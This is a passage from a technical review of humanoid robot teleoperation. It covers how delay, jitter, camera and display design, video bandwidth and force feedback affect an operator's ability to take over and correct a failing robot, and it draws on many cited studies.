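An operator can get used to a steady delay by learning how long to wait and how gently to correct. Jitter makes this harder because the wait keeps changing. An operator who sees no response can't tell whether the command is late or has failed, and may repeat it. *Robotic teleoperation in hazardous environments* describes farm robots whose weak radio links delivered video late and unevenly, so the picture didn't match the robot's current view and some tasks failed.

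The evidence that jitter is worse than an equal steady delay is mixed. Neumeier and colleagues tested both constant and variable delays and found that variation did not consistently make people drive worse. Drivers mostly make smooth, gradual corrections, so they may hardly notice if one picture arrives 50 ms later than the last. But an operator trying to catch a slipping pan has only one or two chances to act, and a single late message could ruin them.

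Holding back early messages removes jitter but adds delay, which lowers the operator's limit in the crossover model. On the android Yui's motion channel, the average round trip of 0.041 seconds and a human reaction time of 0.25 seconds give a limit of 5.4 radians per second. Holding every message to match the slowest, at 0.223 seconds, reduces the limit to 3.3, before any video delay. Designers can choose a shorter hold and accept that a few messages will arrive too late to use. A stop command needs no smoothing and should skip the hold.

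### Why no single delay is safe

The acceptable delay depends on how much the situation changes before a correction takes effect, so these three studies can all be right even though their limits seem very different. AgiBot's team advises developers to aim for less than about 100 ms and says that going lower brings diminishing returns. In *ExtremControl*, halving the delay from 100 to 50 ms doubled the time a ball stayed on the bat. Varga and Haidegger accept 500 ms for care robots.

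The crossover model gives a rough limit on delay for a particular task. If the operator has to reduce an error to a tenth of its size within a time T, the total delay can be at most T/4.6, including about 0.25 seconds for the operator's own reaction. The equipment can therefore add at most 0.40 seconds when three seconds are available, and 0.18 seconds when two are. With only one second, the operator's reaction alone exceeds the limit, even if the equipment adds no delay.

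A single prepared command can tolerate much more delay than continuous steering because the operator waits only once. With one second available and 0.3 seconds of delay in the equipment, an operator who reacts in 0.25 seconds still leaves the robot 0.45 seconds to carry out the command. So an operator may be able to make the robot tighten its grip in time, even if they could never level the pan by steering its wrist. This assumes they already understand what has gone wrong, and working that out often takes longer than any of these delays.

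Slowing the robot also helps, since it then moves less during the delay. But a falling pan or a child running past still moves just as far in that time.

### Smaller movements

One remedy is to make the robot move less than the operator does. At a scale of one half, a 10 cm movement of the operator's hand moves the robot's hand 5 cm. The crossover model explains why this can work. Suppose an operator's crossover frequency is normally 4 radians per second and the total delay is 0.55 seconds. With that delay, the loop is stable only below 2.9 radians per second. If the operator keeps making the same hand movements, halving the scale reduces the crossover frequency to 2 and makes the loop stable.

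In *Optimal Motion Scaling for Delayed Telesurgery*, Lim, Richter and colleagues (2025) tested motion scaling with users of a surgical robot. At some delays, performance differed significantly between scales and between users. The best scale for a given delay also differed from person to person, so they propose fitting the scale to the individual. McRuer's work suggests one reason for these differences. People tend to make larger movements when a machine responds less, which cancels part of the benefit of scaling down, and some may do this more than others.

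Scaling suits a surgeon making small, careful cuts. But in a takeover the operator may need to make a large, fast movement, such as pulling the pan away from someone's arm, and at half scale they would have to move twice as far.

### Predictive displays

A predictive display shows the operator where the robot will be instead of where it was. The operator's computer simulates how the robot will respond to the commands already sent and draws the result over the delayed video. The operator can then steer the drawn robot without waiting.

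*Robotic teleoperation in hazardous environments* reports that one such display for ground vehicles cut completion time by up to 26% at high latency. In another system, overlays showed the intended result before the robot acted, and errors in irreversible tasks fell by more than half. A third method redraws the whole picture from the position the camera should have reached by now. To do this, it estimates how far away everything in the last image is and turns the image into a cloud of points. It is designed for network delays of 250 to 500 ms.

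These displays predict the robot's own movement well because the computer knows the commands, but they can't show an event that the video has not yet delivered. Someone who has just stepped in front of the robot is missing from the picture. In the pan example, the display might show the hand in the right place but still holding the pan when it no longer is. A redrawn picture could be more misleading than an ordinary delayed one, because it looks current.

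### Policies trained on delayed goals

The robot can also compensate for delay if it is given the operator's next movements in advance. *ExtremControl* tested this in simulation. A controller given 0.64 seconds of future motion stayed about 20 ms behind its target, whatever the setting of its joint controllers. Without that information, the lag depended heavily on the setting.

A system that needs to know what a live operator will do next can either wait to see it, which adds delay, or guess. SONIC normally waits for ten frames of the operator's motion, or 200 ms. *HuMiT* cut its total delay from 245 to 145 ms by using a version of SONIC that waits for only four frames.

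In *GAE*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation to compensate for delay. The policy received an old sample of human motion and the sample's age, but its reward depended on how well the robot matched the person's current motion, so it learned to estimate what the person had done since the sample. The researchers varied the delay during training, which lets users set it to match their own equipment, up to 100 ms.

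Anticipation made the robot somewhat less accurate. On about 50 difficult movements such as jumping and crawling, the success rate fell from 93.9% with no anticipation to 92.1% with 100 ms. That is a difference of only about one movement, and success meant keeping every tracked point of the body within 50 cm of its target, which would be far too loose for picking up a cup. The average errors, which are more informative, grew by about a quarter for position and about a third for velocity.

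Wang and colleagues had one operator control two physical Unitree G1 robots at once, one of them with 80 ms of anticipation. In their pictures, that robot keeps up with the operator better than the other. They did not test whether operators completed any task faster or more reliably, so there is no evidence yet that the method improves takeovers. The method also doesn't compensate for the video delay unless the robot anticipates far enough ahead to cover that delay too.

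In the same paper, the researchers removed the human target and fed the robot's own pose back to the policy. A robot that was already walking or dancing could sometimes carry on by itself. They conclude that the policy may have learned how movements usually continue. It needs this to anticipate a smooth movement, but the same tendency could work against an operator who suddenly wants to stop partway.

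### Predicting the operator's next movement

For longer delays, the robot has to predict much further ahead. *Prescient Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (Penco, Mouret and Ivaldi, 2023) describes a robot that carries out commands before the operator gives them, so that the delayed video looks almost live. Suppose commands take 0.75 seconds to reach the robot and video takes 0.75 seconds to return. The robot's newest command is then 0.75 seconds old, and the operator will see the robot's current movement 0.75 seconds from now. For the video to match what the operator is doing when it arrives, the robot has to predict the operator's movement 1.5 seconds ahead.

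It does this with a model trained on earlier movements. The model compares the latest commands with those it has learned and continues the most similar movement. In tests with iCub, a child-sized humanoid, an operator reached for targets, picked up an object and moved a box. According to the earlier version of the work, *Prescient teleoperation of humanoid robots* (2021), the system could compensate for a round-trip delay of about 1.5 seconds but was hard to use above 2 seconds. The tests used one expert operator, so it is unclear how well the method works for beginners or people who move less consistently.

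The method depends on the operator making a familiar movement. According to the 2021 paper, the robot can't anticipate a last-second change, and it returns to following the delayed commands when the operator makes a different movement. Until those changed commands arrive, prediction can make the error worse. If the robot's hand is moving at 20 cm a second and the operator suddenly stops, the hand has already made the next 1.5 seconds of the expected movement by the time the robot receives the change, so it is 30 cm past the intended stopping point. Without prediction, the hand would have stopped late but in the right place.

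A rescue usually begins with an event that the operator did not expect and the model did not predict. With these delays, if the pan slips, the operator sees it 0.75 seconds later and reacts in 0.25 seconds, and the command takes another 0.75 seconds to reach the robot. Predicting the operator's movements can't shorten those 1.75 seconds, because the operator has not yet seen anything to respond to. The robot could respond sooner only by detecting the slip with its own sensors and inferring what the operator would want it to do.

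## What an operator needs to see

An operator can correct for a slipping pan only if the video shows the slip. If the pan is out of frame or behind the robot's fingers, a faster link won't help. *Human-Robot Interface* (Chen, Haas and colleagues, 2006), a review for the US Army, describes a robot that got stuck on a metal rod while searching the ruins of the World Trade Center in 2001. Its operator could not work out from the video what was wrong.

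### Field of view and detail

The field of view is the angle of the scene that the operator can see at once. A camera 60 cm from a worktop shows a strip 69 cm wide if its field of view is 60 degrees, and 2.1 metres wide if it is 120 degrees. With a narrow view, the operator has to move the camera to see the rest of the scene and remember the parts that are no longer in view. In studies that Chen and colleagues review, drivers with a narrow view had more trouble judging their speed, the time left before a collision and the start of a sharp bend.

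*SPOT* (2026) tested how features of a headset display affected people operating a humanoid robot. The researchers removed one feature at a time and timed two tasks, retrieving several objects with both hands and operating a light switch. Narrowing the view slowed retrieval more than any other change. Operators lost sight of one of the objects and had to turn their heads to look for it, which would use up part of the time budget in a takeover.

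A wider lens spreads the same number of pixels over a larger scene. A picture 1,920 pixels across has 32 pixels per degree if it covers 60 degrees, but 16 if it covers 120. A cable 5 mm thick and three metres away is about three pixels wide in the narrower picture and one and a half in the wider one, where compression may erase it. Wide pictures also distort the scene. On a flat picture that covers 120 degrees, objects at the left and right edges look up to four times as wide as they would in the centre. A fisheye lens reduces this stretching but bends straight lines.

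Drivers who see a wide scene squeezed onto a smaller display feel that they are moving faster and tend to slow down, according to Chen and colleagues. The squeezed view also increases mental workload and motion sickness, although in one study it helped people plan routes on a map. One suggestion from that study was to show the scene at its natural scale and let the driver change the field of view electronically.

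The resolution an operator needs depends on the size and distance of what they have to see. Varga and Haidegger report that 1,920 by 1,080 pixels is enough for robotic surgery, but a surgical camera is close to the tissue. More pixels can't make up for poor light or a dirty lens. Bomb-disposal experts complained that black-and-white video from a single camera made small objects hard to handle in bright sun and shadow. Mud and moisture often covered the cameras of rescue and military robots, and steam from a frying pan could also cover a camera.

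### Frame rate

In *Review of Low Frame Rate Effects on Human Performance*, Chen and Thropp (2007) surveyed more than 50 studies and found strong support for a threshold of about 15 images a second for many tasks, and acceptable performance at about 10. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Effects of Low Frame Rate on a Measure for User Performance*, Reddy (1997) asked people to perform a simple heading task in a virtual environment. They were significantly slower and less accurate at 2.3 images a second than at 11.5. At higher rates, each increase helped less.

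Research on virtual-reality headsets points to a much higher frame rate. *Effect of Frame Rate on User Experience, Performance, and Simulator Sickness* compared 60, 90, 120 and 180 images a second and identified 120 as an important threshold. Kim and Kirollos (2026) point out in *Effect of simulator frame rate on pilot training for high-speed fighter aircraft* that only three of the studies in Chen and Thropp's survey used such headsets.

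The two thresholds can both be right because they apply to different parts of the system. A headset has to redraw its picture very often as the wearer's head turns, while the robot's camera has to send new pictures often enough to show what is happening. A headset can redraw the latest picture 120 times a second even if the camera sends only 15 new pictures a second.

Even so, 10 camera images a second may be too few for a rescue. The operator can't see an event until the next image, which comes 17 ms later on average at 30 images a second, but 50 ms later at 10, and up to 100 ms later in the worst case. At 10 images a second, a robot hand moving at half a metre a second travels 5 cm between images. Kim and Kirollos note that performance in the surveyed studies usually stopped improving below 35 images a second, and in some cases at only 5, depending on the task.

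### Depth

A stereo display shows each eye the picture from a different camera, and the operator judges distance from the small differences between the two. The error in this judgement grows with the square of the distance:

δz ≈ z² δ/b

Here z is the distance to the object, b the spacing between the cameras and δ the error in the angle between the two lines of sight. If the cameras are 6.5 cm apart, like human eyes, and each spreads 1,920 pixels over 90 degrees, a one-pixel error shifts an object's apparent distance by 3 mm at half a metre and by 11 cm at three metres. Stereo should therefore help most with objects within the robot's reach.

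The experiments broadly agree that stereo vision helps operators. When the *SPOT* researchers removed it, both tasks took longer because operators misjudged the distance between gripper and target and needed several attempts. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which remote drivers hit fewer obstacles with stereo, and another in which it did not help ship's crane operators judge depth. Cranes work over longer distances, which may explain the difference. In the driving study, stereo also tended to increase motion sickness and stress.

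Of the 22 humanoid systems listed by Darvish and colleagues, 12 use a stereo or headset display and four use an ordinary screen. But in *The Role of Embodiment in Intuitive Whole-Body Teleoperation for Mobile Manipulation* (2025), people took 142 seconds longer to complete a task with a headset, which the researchers attribute to limited depth perception. The headset had no significant effect on scores, which averaged 9.4 out of 10. The extra two minutes are a nuisance in a household chore, but an operator responding to a failure would rarely have that much extra time.

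Another way to show depth is to build a 3D model of the scene from the robots' cameras that the operator can view from outside. *GHOST in the Robots* (2026) tested this with an operator controlling two robots at once. Three of the researchers, all experienced users, each tried nine tasks with the 3D model in a headset, with ordinary camera pictures in the same headset, and with a tablet. They succeeded in 26 of 27 attempts with the model, 22 with the camera pictures and 20 with the tablet. The difference was largest for sweeping with a dustpan, which succeeded three times with the model, once with the camera pictures and never with the tablet. This is only weak evidence for the 3D model, because the participants had helped to build the system and a difference of four attempts could easily be chance.

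### Where to put the cameras

A camera in the robot's head gives the operator a familiar viewpoint, but the robot's own hand often blocks the view of what it is holding. A wrist camera shows the grip up close, but it can only move with the arm. In *Vision in Action*, Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a robot reach for a cup deep inside a shelf. The tier above blocked the wrist camera's view, and a fixed chest camera did not show the cup at all.

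Policies trained on images from a movable head camera beat those trained on images from chest and wrist cameras by 45% in success rate. The comparison did not test human operators, but a shelf that blocks a camera's view also blocks the view of an operator relying on that camera.

The picture can also mislead an operator about which way is up. Chen and colleagues describe accidents at Sandia National Laboratories in which operators of remote vehicles mistook evenly sloping ground for level ground. A camera fixed to a humanoid leans when the robot does, so the operator may not notice the lean if the picture contains no wall or horizon. A horizon line on the display, drawn from the robot's tilt sensor, would help.

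Several cameras can cover one another's blind spots, but people tend to miss changes that happen while they switch views. In the pan example, an operator who switches from the head camera to the wrist camera might not notice that the pan has turned.

### Letting the operator's head steer the camera

An operator can look around without using their hands if the robot's camera follows their head. *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence* (Zaman, ElSayed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 17 people who wore headsets and guided a four-legged robot through a maze with foam walls, photographing certain symbols on the walls. The robot had one camera fixed to its body and another that could turn and tilt. Participants steered the movable camera with either a thumbstick or their head, and made the robot walk with either thumbsticks or a treadmill that let them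 walk in any direction. The table gives estimated averages per run.

| Robot's movement | Movable camera | Time | Wall contacts | Switches between cameras | Presence score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbsticks | Thumbstick | 258 s | 6.1 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Thumbsticks | Head | 178 s | 2.8 | 1.6 | 7.1 |
| Treadmill | Thumbstick | 282 s | 5.1 | 7.5 | 6.6 |
| Treadmill | Head | 214 s | 5.0 | 1.9 | 7.3 |

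Controlling the camera by head movement cut the time by 31% for people who drove with thumbsticks, but the design exaggerates this benefit. Participants who used thumbsticks for everything had to press a button to switch between steering the robot and the camera. On the treadmill, where no switching was needed, head control still cut the time by 24%. The robot also spent less time touching the walls, but the number of wall contacts did not fall significantly.

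The robot walked at no more than half a metre a second and shared a local network with the operator. Network round trips typically took 20 ms or less, but Zaman and colleagues did not measure the full delay from camera to headset. Steering the camera with the head creates a new problem over a longer link.

### Why delay is worse when the camera follows the head

Delay makes the operator see events late. If the camera follows the operator's head, the picture also lags behind their head movements. When they turn their head, the view changes only after the command has reached the robot, motors have turned the camera and new video has come back.

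When the picture lags behind a turn of the head, the operator's inner ear senses a movement that their eyes don't see. *Perceptual Requirements for Low-Latency Head-Mounted Displays* (2026) identifies such conflicts as a main cause of motion sickness from displays. The error in the picture grows with the delay and with the speed of the movement. Xiong and colleagues consider a delay of less than 10 ms acceptable and say that consumer headsets achieve this in games. Chen and colleagues report that people can detect delays as short as 10 to 20 ms. A camera that has to physically turn at the other end of a network can hardly be that fast.

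The lag also makes operators misjudge direction. If someone turns their head at 100 degrees a second and the picture is 100 ms late, it shows a part of the scene 10 degrees away from where they are facing. If they reach for a handle 60 cm away at that moment, they may miss it by about 10 cm. The delays of 50 to 150 ms reported for *Teleopit*, whose humanoid has a head-driven camera, would cause errors of 5 to 15 degrees at the same head speed. The error disappears once the head is still, so a careful operator has to wait after turning before they reach.

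Kim and Kirollos cite an analysis of 41 simulator studies in which headsets made people sicker than monitors did, and low resolution and long lag made the sickness worse. By contrast, Zaman and colleagues' participants reported almost no symptoms, averaging about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 3 in every condition. But the researchers had excluded anyone who said they were prone to motion sickness, and an average run lasted three to five minutes. We can't infer from these scores how an operator would feel several hours into a shift.

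### Drawing the view on the operator's side

One remedy is for the robot to send a wider picture than the headset displays. The headset then cuts out the part that matches the operator's current head direction, without waiting for the robot. Allowing for an error of 15 degrees on every side of a 90-degree view requires a 120-degree picture, which needs about 1.8 times as many pixels to keep the same detail. This works when the operator turns their head but not when they lean sideways, because leaning should make nearby objects shift against distant ones, which a flat picture cannot show.

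The robot's own movements can also turn the picture when the operator's head is still. *SPOT* counters this by holding the view steady relative to the room while the robot's body turns. Removing this feature mainly affected the light-switch task.

Xiong and colleagues' remedy works when the operator leans as well as when they turn their head. They mounted a phone with a depth sensor on a robot arm that serves as a neck. Software turns each image into a 3D cloud of coloured points, and the headset redraws the cloud from the operator's latest head position about 150 times a second. The view responds to head movement in less than 7 ms. The robot's neck follows more slowly, and its camera updates the cloud about ten times a second. Parts of the scene that the camera has not yet captured appear as small gaps.

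Eight people who had used neither system before tried this one and ordinary stereo video on the cup task, without knowing which was the researchers' own. The 3D view caused significantly less motion sickness, and six of the eight preferred it. But participants took slightly longer with it, and Xiong and colleagues say its lower picture quality can make fine work difficult.

Both remedies can make a long shift bearable and help the operator aim, but neither lets the operator see a failure any sooner. If the pan slips, the operator can turn their head smoothly while the picture still shows the pan in its old position. With a cloud refreshed ten times a second, the slip may take up to 100 ms longer to appear.

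### Whether presence improves performance

Presence is the operator's feeling of being at the robot's location. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire after the task. Zaman and colleagues used six questions, each answered on a scale from 1 to 10. Others look for physical reactions, such as a startle or a change in heart rate. The two methods do not always give the same result. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people entered a stressful virtual environment with a delay of either 50 or 90 ms. Their heart rates changed significantly more with the shorter delay, but their ratings of presence did not differ significantly.

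Designers often aim for presence, the feeling of being at the remote site, because they assume it helps people work better. Good displays tend to improve both presence and performance, so a correlation between the two does not show that one causes the other. A better test is to change presence while keeping the picture the same.

Zaman and colleagues' treadmill comes close to this, because it changed how people moved the robot but not what they could see. Among those who steered the camera by thumbstick, the treadmill raised the presence score from 5.5 to 6.6 but did not significantly improve their speed or reduce their wall contacts. With the head-driven camera, presence was about the same with or without the treadmill, but people on the treadmill took 20% longer and touched the walls more often.

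The test is imperfect because a treadmill is also harder to control than a thumbstick, which could have offset any benefit from presence. Still, it does not support the idea that presence alone makes people work better. A developer who wants to know whether operators can rescue a robot should measure how quickly they notice and correct failures rather than how strongly they feel present.

### How much data the pictures need

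Chen and colleagues calculate the data rate of uncompressed video by multiplying images per second, pixels per image and bits per pixel. For example, a humanoid might send two video streams of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, one for each eye, and a 640 by 480 stream from its wrist, all at 30 images per second. At 24 bits per pixel, the total is 3.2 billion bits per second.

Few links can carry that much. An encoder that sends mainly the changes between images could plausibly deliver good live video at 0.1 bits per pixel. At that rate, the two main pictures would need 12.4 million bits per second (Mbps) and the wrist picture 0.9. The total, 13.4 Mbps, is within the range that Varga and Haidegger give for care robots.

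Now suppose the link narrows to 4.5 Mbps, about a third of what the robot needs. The table compares four ways to respond.

| Response | Data rate | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Compress three times as hard | 4.5 Mbps | Fine texture and thin edges |
| Halve the width and height of the main pictures | 4.0 Mbps | Small or distant objects |
| Send 10 images a second instead of 30 | 4.5 Mbps | Smooth motion; events wait up to 67 ms longer |
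| Send the picture for one eye only | 7.1 Mbps, still too much | Stereo depth |

Many live encoders begin by compressing harder, so fine detail is lost first. The operator might still see the pan but not the scratch on its handle that shows it is turning. Lowering the frame rate saves less than one would expect from the table, because images further apart in time differ more and are harder to compress.

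Participants using Zaman and colleagues' robot photographed about 99% of the symbols they were looking for, even though they saw much less than the full set of pictures. The robot sent 15 images a second, each 960 by 540 pixels, which is a quarter of the pixels in the example's main pictures. However, the symbols didn't move, and participants had no time limit.

Better picture quality adds little delay as long as the link has spare capacity. In the example, each set of three images contains about 445,000 bits, which take 22 ms to cross a 20 Mbps link. Reducing the quality enough to halve the data would save only 11 ms. But if the link drops to 10 Mbps while the robot keeps producing 13.4 Mbps of images, unsent images pile up. The delay then grows by about a quarter of a second every second, so after four seconds the operator sees images that are about a second old.

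Lv and colleagues' system prevents this by discarding old images, but a robot that does this may then have to send a complete set of pictures. If that set is five times the average size, it takes 0.22 seconds to cross the 10 Mbps link. Zaman and colleagues' robot avoided the problem by compressing every image separately, so losing one did not spoil the next. Separately compressed images can easily need ten times as much data, or 134 Mbps in the example.

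The right compromise between sharpness and delay depends on what the operator has to decide. If a pan is slipping, a blurred current image is more useful than a sharp one from a second ago. If the operator needs to read a bottle's label before the robot pours from it, the robot can hold still until a sharp image arrives.

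## Whether force feedback helps

A picture can show an operator a pan in the robot's hand but not how tightly the fingers are gripping it. The engineer Raymond Goertz faced this problem in the 1940s and 1950s, when he built machines for handling radioactive material from behind a shielding wall. His first machines used on-off switches and gave no feeling of contact, which made them slow and awkward, according to Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues (2016) in *Telerobotics*. Goertz then linked pairs of arms with gears and cables so the operator could feel what the far arm touched. Modern force feedback replaces the cables with motors that push on the operator's hand to reproduce the robot's contact forces.

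### How delay makes contact unstable

Bilateral control sends the operator's motion to the robot and returns the contact force to the operator. In one common design, the controller moves each end toward the other's position, as if a spring and a damper joined the operator's hand to the robot's. The operator feels the weight and friction of the robot's arm as well as the object. Another design returns only the force measured by a sensor at the robot's hand. This makes contact feel clearer but the loop less stable, because against a hard surface a tiny movement produces a large force, which pushes the operator's hand back and reverses the movement.

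Delay makes the problem worse by adding energy. Suppose the robot's hand touches a surface that pushes back with 10 newtons (N) for every centimetre it is pressed in, and the round-trip delay is 0.1 seconds. The operator pushes in by 1 cm over 0.1 seconds, then withdraws at the same speed. On the way in, the operator feels no force because none has come back yet. On the way out, the delayed force rises to 10 N and adds 0.05 joules to the motion of the operator's hand. A real spring can return only the energy stored in it, but here the motors in the controls supply the energy. The operator's hand may fly back, and the robot's hand may then lose contact and strike the surface again.

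If the operator's hand rocks back and forth by a distance A at frequency ω, the energy it gains in each cycle is

E = πKA² sin(ωτ)

where K is the stiffness of the surface and τ the round-trip delay. Damping, which resists motion in proportion to speed, can absorb this energy if its total strength is at least Kτ. In the example that is 100 N for each metre per second, so the operator has to push with 10 N just to move the robot's hand through empty air at 10 cm a second.

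In *Intercontinental multimodal Tele-Cooperation using a Humanoid Robot*, Peer, Hirche and colleagues describe an operator in Munich who controlled the right arm of HRP-2, a humanoid in Tsukuba, Japan, and felt the forces at its wrist. The operator and a person standing beside the robot lifted an object together, moved it and put it down. The round-trip delay was 278 ms. To keep the system stable, the researchers had to set the damping on the robot's side so high that moving the hand at 10 cm a second took 20 N, about the weight of two litres of water. This resistance is tolerable for a slow lift but would hinder a fast movement, such as snatching a pan away from a child.

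### Passivity and transparency

A system is passive if it never gives out more energy than it has received, plus whatever it had stored at the start. For a remotely operated robot, the condition is

∫ (F_h v_h − F_e v_r) dt ≥ −E₀

Here F_h v_h is the power the operator puts in, F_e v_r is the power the robot delivers to the object, and E₀ is the energy stored at the start. Passivity is useful because connecting two passive systems produces another passive system. Walls and cups are passive, and people seem to interact stably with passive machines. A designer can therefore guarantee stability without a model of the kitchen or the operator.

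Transparency is the degree to which the operator feels the object as though touching it directly. Engineers measure it by comparing the impedance (the ratio of force to velocity) that the operator feels with the impedance of the object itself. With a perfectly transparent system, a wall would feel as hard as it is, and the operator would feel no resistance when moving the robot through empty air.

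*Stability and Transparency in Bilateral Teleoperation* (Lawrence, 1993) analysed a general design with four channels, which send both force and velocity in both directions. Using all four gives the most faithful feel, but the paper showed that this transparency conflicts with passivity. If an operator accelerates a 4 kg robot arm to half a metre per second, the arm gains 0.5 joules of kinetic energy. If the system hides the arm's mass, the operator feels nothing and puts in no energy, yet the arm can deliver 0.5 joules to whatever it hits. A passive system therefore has to let the operator feel the mass.

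### Sending waves instead of forces

In 1989 Robert Anderson and Mark Spong found a way to keep a delayed link passive by making it behave like an electrical transmission line, which carries energy without creating any. In 1991 Günter Niemeyer and Jean-Jacques Slotine developed this into a method called wave variables.

The operator's computer does not send the velocity v of the hand directly. It combines v with the force F into an outgoing wave:

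u = (bv + F)/√(2b)

When the wave u arrives, the robot's controller uses it and the force F on the robot to calculate the velocity to follow, v = (√(2b)u − F)/b. It then sends back a wave, w = (bv − F)/√(2b), which the operator's computer uses to calculate how hard the controls should push. The power Fv equals u²/2 − w²/2, so each wave carries a definite amount of energy. A constant delay of any length makes that energy arrive later but adds none, so the link stays passive.

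The drawback is a distorted feel, which depends on the constant b. For slow movements, and ignoring the arm's own mass, the equations give empty air an apparent mass of bT and a rigid wall an apparent stiffness of b/T, where T is the one-way latency. If b is 20 newton-seconds per metre and T is 100 ms, moving an empty hand feels like pushing 2 kg, and a rigid wall seems to give by 5 cm under a push of 10 N. Doubling b halves the give but doubles the apparent mass. With b at 20 and a latency of 10 ms, the apparent mass falls to 0.2 kg and the give to 5 mm.

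Niemeyer and colleagues suggest that the operator should ideally lower b when there is no risk of contact and raise it just before contact. This suits a planned task, but someone who has just taken over from a failing policy may not know when the robot is about to touch something.

### Adding damping only when it is needed

Blake Hannaford and Jee-Hwan Ryu proposed a different remedy, time-domain passivity control. A program called a passivity observer adds up the energy going in and out, multiplying force by velocity and by the time since the last measurement. As long as the total is positive, the system does nothing. If it falls below zero by an amount ΔE, a passivity controller adds just enough damping to absorb the excess during the next time step Δt:

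α = ΔE/(v² Δt)

Suppose the excess energy is 0.2 millijoules, the time step is 1 ms and the hand moves at 10 cm a second. The controller must then add damping of 20 newton-seconds per metre, which resists the hand with a force of 2 N. At a tenth of that speed, it must add a hundred times the damping and the force rises to 20 N, which may exceed what the motors can produce.

Free movement feels lighter than it does with permanent damping, which designers have to set for the worst delay they expect. But the damping comes in bursts, which the operator may feel as jolts unrelated to anything the robot has touched. The damping can also remove real information. In the example of the 1 cm push, the total would turn negative as soon as the delayed force began to help the hand move back, so the controller would cancel that force and the operator would barely feel the surface.

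Some newer methods prevent excess energy instead of correcting it. Niemeyer and colleagues describe one in which each end has an energy allowance and sends part of it to the other end in small packets. The controller may apply a force only if its allowance covers the energy required. If the network loses a packet, the system loses a little energy, as it would through friction. This failure is safe, although the operator feels weaker forces.

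### Why 1,000 updates a second does not mean a delay of 1 ms

Force-feedback controls often update their forces about 1,000 times a second. Between updates the motors hold the last force, so on average the force is half an interval out of date. This delay adds energy, as a network delay does. If the handle has natural damping b, the maximum stiffness of a wall it can stably imitate is 2b/Δt, where Δt is the update interval. With damping of 1 newton-second per metre, the limit is 2,000 N per metre at 1,000 updates a second but only 100 N per metre at 50 updates a second, which would feel like a cushion. A slow loop also cannot reproduce vibrations of several hundred cycles a second, which people can feel.

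The equipment at each end needs a fast update rate. HRP-2's joint controllers ran 1,000 times a second and took their targets from a loop that ran 200 times a second. The network between Germany and Japan carried only 50 packets a second, but Peer and colleagues had found in preliminary tests that this rate did not noticeably harm performance. The latency was still well over 100 ms, so the information was at least that old when it arrived, however often new packets came.

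Varga and Haidegger blur this distinction when they associate high-quality force feedback with a loop of under a millisecond on future 6G networks. At the speed of light in glass fibre, a one-millisecond round trip would keep the operator within 100 km of the robot, even if the equipment added no delay. Fast local loops remove the need for such a network, but they can't make the signal of a contact reach the operator sooner. In practice, force feedback depends heavily on the link. From 2004, the German space agency's ROKVISS arm, mounted outside the International Space Station, gave an operator on the ground detailed force feedback over a direct link with a delay of about 20 ms. An earlier space robot, ROTEX, had a delay of six to seven seconds and could not use force feedback.

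### Effects on force, time and success

Nitsch and Färber pooled 32 studies of teleoperation with and without touch cues, and examined force control, completion time and errors separately. Three other meta-analyses report effect sizes for similar outcomes as Hedges' g, which is the average improvement divided by the spread of the results, with a slight correction for small samples. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

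| Meta-analysis | Force | Completion time | Accuracy or success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Effects of Force Feedback on Surgical Task Performance* (21 studies) | 0.82 average, 1.09 peak | −0.05 | 0.61 |
| *The Benefits of Haptic Feedback in Telesurgery and other Teleoperation Systems* | 0.64–0.78 | 0.22 | 0.62–0.75 |
| Bergholz, Ferle and Weber (2023), in *The benefits of haptic feedback in robot assisted surgery and their moderators* (56 papers) | 0.83 average, 0.69 peak | 0.83 | 1.50 accuracy, 0.80 success |

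The reviews agree that people press less hard when they can feel the contact, but their estimates of the effect on speed range from none to large. Bergholz and colleagues included only papers since 2013, so better equipment may explain their larger estimate, but selective publication could too. The experiments they included averaged only 14 people each, and small experiments that find no effect are less likely to be published. "Success" in their data mostly means identifying the right tissue by pressing on it, a task in which one would expect touch to help.

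In studies of two recent surgical robots, operators used less force when they had force feedback. In Ueda, Miyahara and colleagues' *Impact of a pneumatic surgical robot with haptic feedback function* (2023), six people moved grains of puffed rice with a robot called Saroa. Their grip force averaged 2.14 N without feedback and 0.63 N with it. *Force in robotic thoracic surgery* covers 444 chest operations by 73 American surgeons using the da Vinci 5, a robot launched in 2024 that measures force at the tips of its instruments. The median force was 1.79 N with feedback off and 1.32 N on the highest setting, a drop of 26%. The settings were not assigned at random, so the difference may have arisen because gentler surgeons preferred stronger feedback.

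In *Novel force feedback technology improves suturing in robotic-assisted surgery* (2024), Servais, Rashidi and colleagues randomly assigned 29 novice surgeons to stitch pig tissue with or without force feedback, and reported that those with feedback sutured better. The research team included staff of Intuitive Surgical, which makes the da Vinci robots.

### Novices and experts

Force feedback helps people with little experience most. In Bergholz and colleagues' analysis, the effect on force was 0.98 for people without surgical training and 0.68 for novice surgeons. For experts it was 0.15, which was not significant. Experts seem to judge force by watching how the tissue deforms. The surgeon who removed a gallbladder from across the Atlantic in 2001 had no force feedback and relied entirely on sight.

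Varga and Haidegger's five-person trial seems to contradict this, because force feedback helped the experienced participants but added to the novices' mental load. Both results could be right, since a novice may press less hard but have to concentrate more to interpret the forces. Five people are too few to settle the matter, and some evidence suggests that the extra load fades with practice. In *Simulation training with haptic feedback of instrument vibrations reduces resident workload*, 12 trainee surgeons performed five simulated operations. One of the two groups felt the vibrations of their instruments during the first four. That group reported a lower workload than the other in the fourth operation and in the fifth, when the vibrations were off.

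An employer therefore can't expect force feedback to improve takeovers as soon as it is added to an operator's controls. An operator who feels it for the first time during an emergency may find it distracting.

### Humanoids and robot hands

Tests with humanoids and robot hands have so far produced much weaker results than tests in surgery. In Graves, Kong and colleagues' *Evaluating Lightweight Contact Feedback in Dual-Operator Collaborative Humanoid Teleoperation* (2026), 16 pairs of people took part, with each pair controlling two Unitree G1 humanoids. The robots knelt on either side of a table and had to lift a crate together, turn it upside down and later turn it back. Every pair tried video alone, video with a sound when each finger made contact, video with a glove that vibrated at the matching finger, and video with both.

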